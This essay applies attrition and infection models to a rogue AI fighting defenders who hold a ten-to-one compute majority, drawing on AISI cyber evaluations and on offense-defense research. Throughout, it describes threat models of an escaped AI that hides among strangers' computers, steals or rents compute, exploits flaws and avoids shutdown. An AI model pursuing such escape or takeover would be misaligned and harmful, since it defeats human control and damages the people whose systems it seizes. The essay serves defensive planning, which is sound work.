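Nobody appears to have published a model that applies the equations for attrition, infection and hidden forces together to a rogue AI, so the comparison below is new arithmetic. It uses equations written for armies and worms, and assumes the defenders have ten machines for every one the AI holds. It shows what a majority is worth under each set of assumptions, but doesn't estimate how likely the defenders are to win.

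### A ten-to-one majority in each model

Suppose all machines have the same computing power, so a ten-to-one majority in compute is also a ten-to-one majority in machines. The table gives the effectiveness that each of the AI's machines must exceed for the AI to win, as a multiple of a defending machine's effectiveness. In the last two rows, effectiveness is the rate at which a machine takes over the other side's machines.

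| How the fight works | Even split | 10 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides destroy machines they can see (square law) | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Both sides fire blindly (linear law) | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Only the AI can see its targets | 0.005 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Both sides take over machines, and defenders need two machines to clean one | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Both sides take over machines, and one machine is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 |

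The third row uses the earlier example of 100 machines hidden among 10,000. Hiding helps the AI as much as making each of its machines 200 times as effective. Each tenfold increase in the majority still offsets a 100-fold increase in the effectiveness of each AI machine, as under the square law.

In the last row, a majority only delays the faster side's victory. If the AI captures machines faster than the defenders clean them, by a margin of 0.1 per hour, it takes 23 hours to overcome a ten-to-one majority, growing from one machine in eleven to half of them. A hundred-to-one majority doubles that time. If nobody cleans machines and the AI spreads at Code Red's early rate, a ten-to-one majority lasts 1.3 hours.

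A majority can decide the outcome if cleaning a machine takes two defenders. In the earlier example, the defenders need two thirds of the machines to win. They lose every machine if they start with an even split, but end up with all of them if they start with a ten-to-one majority. Once they are well past the two-thirds threshold, more machines add almost nothing.

All of this assumes that the AI can capture any machine. If it relies on one flaw, it can capture only the machines that have that flaw. To match the defenders' computing power, it has to capture 45 percent of their machines if they start with a ten-to-one majority, and 49.5 percent if they start with a hundred-to-one majority. The tenfold increase in computing power therefore hardly helps the defenders. But if they keep every flaw to less than 45 percent of their machines, defenders with a ten-to-one majority would still have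 a majority after losing every machine with a particular flaw.

### The race to find flaws

Defenders can also use their computing power to find and fix flaws before the AI finds them. Suppose both sides search independently and with equal skill, and each side's chance of finding a given flaw in the next hour is proportional to its computing power. With a ten-to-one majority, the defenders find each flaw first with probability 10/11, or about 91 percent.

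Even a 10-to-1 majority may not make the defenders safe, because the AI may need only one flaw. If there are ten flaws, the defenders find all of them first with probability (10/11)¹⁰, or 39 percent, so the AI finds at least one first with probability 61 percent. To reduce that to 5 percent, the defenders would need a majority of about 194 to 1. With 100 flaws, they would need about 1,950 to 1, because the required majority grows in proportion to the number of flaws.

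Real software has many flaws. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in November 2026 that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). With a tenth of the defenders' compute, the AI would still be first to find about 91 of 1,000 flaws. Most flaws don't give an attacker control of a machine, so fewer flaws matter, but probably more than ten.

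Assuming that the two sides search independently understates the defenders' advantage. If both sides ran the same model and came across flaws in the same order, the side with ten times the computing power would find every flaw first. The AI's chance of finding one first comes from luck or from searching places the defenders neglect.

A head start greatly improves the defenders' odds. Suppose they take ten days on average to find a given flaw and the AI takes 100. If they begin h days before the AI, the probability that a given flaw is still there when the AI starts is e^(−h/10), and the AI's chance of finding that flaw first falls by the same factor. Layered defenses also help. If the AI has to get through three layers, each with ten flaws of its own, it must find at least one flaw in every layer before the defenders do.

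| Defenders' head start | Chance that the AI gets through one layer | Chance that it gets through three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 23% |
| 10 days | 29% | 2.4% |
| 20 days | 12% | 0.2% |
| 30 days | 4% | 0.01% |

Layers also make a larger majority more valuable. With no head start, increasing the majority from 10:1 to 100:1 cuts the AI's chance of getting past a single layer from 61 percent to 9.5 percent, and its chance of getting past all three layers of a three-layer defense from 23 percent to less than 0.1 percent.

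These figures assume that the defenders fix each flaw the moment they find it. In practice somebody has to write and test a patch, and then the owners have to install it. Let a be the AI's rate of finding a given flaw and δ the delay between the defenders' discovery and the installed patch. The AI then gets to use the flaw with probability

1 − (10/11) × e^(−aδ)

If the defenders have a ten-to-one compute majority, *a* is one per 100 days and patching takes the median 87 days, the probability is 62 percent for each flaw. Unlimited computing power for the defenders would lower it only to 58 percent. Cutting the patching delay to a week would lower it to 15 percent, even if the majority stayed at ten to one.

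Even this favors the defenders, because it assumes that the AI learns nothing from their patches. An AI that can turn a patch into an exploit doesn't need to find the flaw itself. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley, 2026) describes a test in which a researcher at Anthropic gave a downloadable model the public details of a fix for the Chrome browser. The model turned them into a working exploit chain in eight hours, for $20.40.

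### How much of a head start defenders get

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that models anyone can download trailed the best closed models in hacking ability by 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Defenders with access to the best closed models therefore have several months to search for flaws before a criminal can download a model of similar ability. That would be ample time in the example above, provided the defenders also installed the patches.

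AI companies have tried to lengthen this head start. In August 2026, OpenAI delayed the release of its Astra model because it had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. Days later, the company gave vetted defenders a version of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with fewer restrictions on security work (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026).

However, an older model can't prepare defenders for everything. The security company Irregular found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra discovered and exploited several zero-day flaws, some in widely used software, that GPT-5.6 Sol had not identified. Defenders searching with Sol might have missed the flaws they needed the head start for.

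A rogue AI could also be its developer's newest model. The developer would have the same weights, but its staff might hesitate to give other copies access to every important system just after one had turned on them. If they used an older model instead, the rogue AI would have the head start.

### Does security go to whoever spends more?

In April 2026 two programmers disagreed about whether more computing power can make up for a weaker model. Their argument began with AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had given only to selected organizations. The test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

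AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The models were still making progress when they reached that limit.

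In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Breunig concluded that hardening a system requires using more tokens to find exploits than attackers will. He compared this to proof of work, the method by which many cryptocurrencies reward whoever does the most computing. He also concluded that companies that depend on the same open-source program can share the cost of securing it, although a widely used program also attracts more attackers.

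Breunig put the price of one attempt at $12,500. Crosley points out that this figure charges all 100 million tokens at the output rate, which is five times the input rate. AISI later priced runs of the same size at about $85 for Opus 4.6 and as little as $1.19 for a Chinese model, though neither model finished the attack. The lower price means that far more attackers can afford to take part, but it doesn't refute Breunig's argument, because it reduces costs for both sides.

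If Breunig is right, any compute majority should be enough as long as the defenders use it on the right systems, but that condition is hard to meet. Suppose the defenders have ten times the AI's compute and spread it evenly over 100 systems that have no software in common, while the AI puts all of its compute into one. On that system the AI has ten times the defenders' compute, so it finds each flaw first with probability 10/11. If all 100 systems run the same software, the defenders keep their majority, because a flaw that one of them finds is fixed for everyone.

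The comparison with cryptocurrency also understates the risk in a long race. A miner with one eleventh of the computing power earns about one eleventh of the rewards, which does the other miners little harm, but a rogue AI that finds one eleventh of the flaws first might need only one of them to do serious harm.

Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database, objected to the proof-of-work analogy itself on his blog, antirez. In proof of work, a computer that keeps guessing is certain to find an answer eventually, but a model that keeps examining the same code will exhaust its different lines of thought. Further attempts then add nothing, because the model's intelligence limits what it can find.

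Sanfilippo's example is a flaw in the networking code of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The code fails to check one value and a number can overflow, which together send the program into a branch it should never enter. To find the flaw, a model has to identify both problems and how they combine. The weaker models he tried sometimes reported one of them as a bug without making the connection. Somewhat stronger models were less likely to report anything, because they made fewer false guesses but still couldn't find the real flaw. He concluded that better models, and earlier access to them, will matter more than the number of processors.

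One flaw is weak evidence, but AISI's later tests support the same conclusion. They also show that extra tokens still help a model that is good enough to use them.

| Simulated attack | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (April 2026) | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones (May 2026) | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones (May 2026) | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
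| The Last Ones (July 2026) | Kimi K3, a downloadable model | 1 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (December 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy (December 2026) | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy (December 2026) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* found that recent models benefit disproportionately from larger token budgets. The weaker GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of The Last Ones, then stalled with plenty of tokens left. Sanfilippo would expect this, but AISI cautions that the model may have been unable to carry out a long plan, rather than lacking the knowledge to get past a particular step.

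The Last Ones is a weakly defended network with a route for the attacker built in. AISI's latest results, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), come from a harder simulation with stronger security and no planted route. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the simulation, and its chief executive had expected it to hold for much longer, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

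A typical run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, so in this test, using the newer model was equivalent to having about 2.6 times the budget. A ten-to-one compute majority could make up for that difference, but it might not make up for the difference between either model and GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time.

An example shows how the two views fit together. Suppose the AI can find all 1,000 flaws in a program, while the defenders' best model could find only 950 of them even if it searched forever. More compute helps the defenders find those 950 before the AI does, but the other 50 stay open to the AI no matter how much compute the defenders use. If the defenders have the better model, there are no flaws that only the AI can find, so it can succeed only by getting lucky and finding one before they do.

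How often a weaker model misses important flaws is therefore crucial, and the evidence is mixed. Astra found zero-days that Sol had missed. But when the same company tested Sol two months earlier, Sol's predecessor, GPT-5.5, had also found the most severe flaws that Sol found, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. New models may vary widely in how much they add to what defenders can find.

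None of AISI's tests shows how a model would fare against a majority that fights back. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the limits of the Zero Energy result. The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no people or AI systems responded to the attack. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and a built-in Windows defense that didn't work well in the simulation. The network was also small, with no real users and no cloud services.

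One of the limits was a mistake in the router's configuration, which let the models pass off their own connections as coming from inside the network. They could then reach protected servers without first breaking into the machines at the edge. The calculation for three layers treats each layer of defense as a separate obstacle, but this mistake let the models skip one. A stolen administrator's password could let an attacker bypass several layers at once.

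### What happens when both sides invest more

A ten-to-one majority can mean ten computers against one or ten million against one million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that the total matters as well as the ratio. Some earlier writers defined the balance between attack and defense as the ratio of spending at which the attacker wins. If $3 million is just enough to overcome $1 million, that definition implies $6 million is just enough to overcome $2 million.

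Garfinkel and Dafoe replace the fixed ratio with a function F(A, D), the success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who invests D. In their example, a country builds a wall along its border. If it can afford to wall off only half, the attacker goes around. Twice the money closes the gap, so the second half of the wall is worth much more than the first. France's Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border, and Germany exploited this gap when it invaded in 1940.

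They conclude that more investment on both sides first helps the attacker, who finds gaps the defender has left, and later helps the defender, who eventually covers them all. They expect this pattern both in ground invasions and in the search for undiscovered flaws.

The race for flaws can illustrate the pattern. Let s be the share of flaws that the AI has found so far. Defenders who search independently and ten times as much have missed a share (1 − s)¹⁰. The share that the AI knows about and the defenders don't is therefore s(1 − s)¹⁰. For a program with 1,000 flaws, this gives:

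| Share of flaws the AI has found | Share the defenders have found | Flaws known only to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 9 |
| 9% | 61% | 35 |
| 20% | 89% | 21 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.5 |

The AI's advantage peaks when it has found one in eleven of the flaws, and then nearly disappears. If computing power were split evenly, the peak would come much later, when the AI had found half of the flaws and 250 were known only to it. A compute majority for the defenders therefore makes the dangerous period shorter and less dangerous. If AI systems on both sides are about to search far more thoroughly than people did, the defenders should want to get through that period quickly.

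The recovery at the end depends on the number of flaws being limited and on the defenders fixing the ones they find. Suppose instead that new code adds 100 flaws a month and owners take three months to install each patch. Even if both sides could find every flaw almost instantly, the AI would always have about 300 flaws to use. Searching faster wouldn't reduce that number, so the defenders would have to install patches sooner or write code with fewer flaws.

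### Can defenders put their majority to work?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, makes the most optimistic argument for a compute majority. He calls its premise the strategy-stealing assumption, after a type of proof in game theory in which one player copies the other's winning strategy. Suppose that people and the AI systems loyal to them control 99 percent of the world's resources and a hostile AI controls 1 percent. They could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and each group could copy whatever the AI does. Together, the groups should on average end up with 99 percent of the influence over the future, and they might do better by cooperating to shut the AI down.

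The argument works well for the race to find flaws. Ten groups, each the size of the AI, would together find ten elevenths of the flaws first on average, as the assumption predicts. But that average is reassuring only if the AI can do limited damage with the flaws it finds first. If one of those flaws gives access to most of the world's machines, the groups don't protect them by finding the rest.

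Defenders also can't use all of the AI's tactics. The AI can hide among strangers' computers and break into any machine it finds useful, while defenders have to run visible services and respect other people's property. If defenders stole computing power too, they would be taking it from the people they are trying to protect.

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, is much more pessimistic. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can.) He expects that in many scenarios powerful, well-behaved AIs would fail to stop a hostile one, because attack may be easier than defense, people may not trust the good AIs enough to let them act, and the defenders may lack the resources they need. He thinks better cybersecurity and international coordination are unlikely to solve this. The remaining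 options he considers are extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, or relying on friendly AIs that don't accept human correction.

Trust can matter as much as the size of the majority. Data centers spend most of their time serving customers, and their owners would be reluctant to hand them over to an AI system for defense. A rogue AI has no customers and could use all of its computing power. If owners let the defensive AI use 5 percent of theirs, defenders with a ten-to-one majority would put only half as much computing power into the conflict as the rogue AI. Byrnes's pessimism therefore depends partly on how people would behave in an emergency, when owners might let the defensive AI use much more.

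The law could also hold back defensive systems. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that an AI that obeys its owners would have to stay within the law, because they would be liable for its actions. It might not be allowed to stop a hostile AI on somebody else's computers. Courts have authorized such operations against botnets, but a court order takes time. A tenfold majority would gain the defenders 2.9 hours against the AI agents in Palisade's simulation, so they would probably need an order that a judge had approved in advance.

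Dave Chismon of the NCSC warned in September 2026 that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses little if an agent's exploit crashes the target, but a hospital that lets an agent change its systems could lose patient records, so it needs someone to check the agent's work first.

AISI ran into this problem when it used AI to search for weaknesses in its own research platform. Crosley reports that the tokens for the whole project cost less than £1,000, but that AISI needed its most experienced engineers to pick out the important findings. Ten times as much computing power would mainly give such a team a longer list of findings to read, unless AI systems could also do the sorting.

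The attacks that followed in the fall were consistent with Chismon's concern. By November the NCSC had seen a "marked rise" in attacks that used AI, but none of the weaknesses involved were new, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The victims needed to fix known weaknesses, so more computing power for finding flaws would not have helped them.

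*Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, likewise says that AI could help defenders more than attackers if it can reliably do the work that now overwhelms defenders and if they can keep up with the faster discovery of flaws. CSET considers that outcome far from guaranteed. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that a shortage of skilled people used to limit the number of attacks. If AI removes that limit for attackers while many defenders still rely on people, a majority of the world's computing power won't help the organizations that aren't using it.

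Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that favor defense and nine that favor attack, and found no single answer to which side AI will help. Several of the arguments correspond to calculations in this field. Defenders outnumber attackers, which supports the case for a majority, and attackers have to get through every defense, which supports the case for layers. But an attacker needs only one success and can choose when and where to strike. Lohn doesn't pick a side because he thinks AI changes these factors separately, depending on how capable it becomes and who has access to it. The calculations support him, since the same ten-to-one majority is decisive under the square law but almost irrelevant in a fast outbreak.

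Some researchers have begun to plan for "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents", AI systems that could attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without human oversight. They doubt that any one defense would be reliable, so they recommend delaying the spread of such systems, hardening likely targets, detecting attacks and disrupting the agents' operations. They don't expect early agents to survive long outside human control, because an escaped agent would have to run its own servers, coordinate its copies, pay its bills and avoid shutdown while staying focused on its own goals.

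One of their proposals is that the companies that own most of the powerful processors check who their customers are and refuse to rent to an AI agent, since the AI may try to rent processors as well as steal them. This use of a compute majority would slow the AI's growth without requiring the defenders to win a race. If the growth rate is proportional to the number of suitable machines the AI can reach, and the defenders block access to nine tenths of them, the rate falls by a factor of ten. The copies in Palisade's simulation would then double about every nine hours instead of every 53 minutes, and a tenfold majority would give the defenders 29 hours instead of 2.9.
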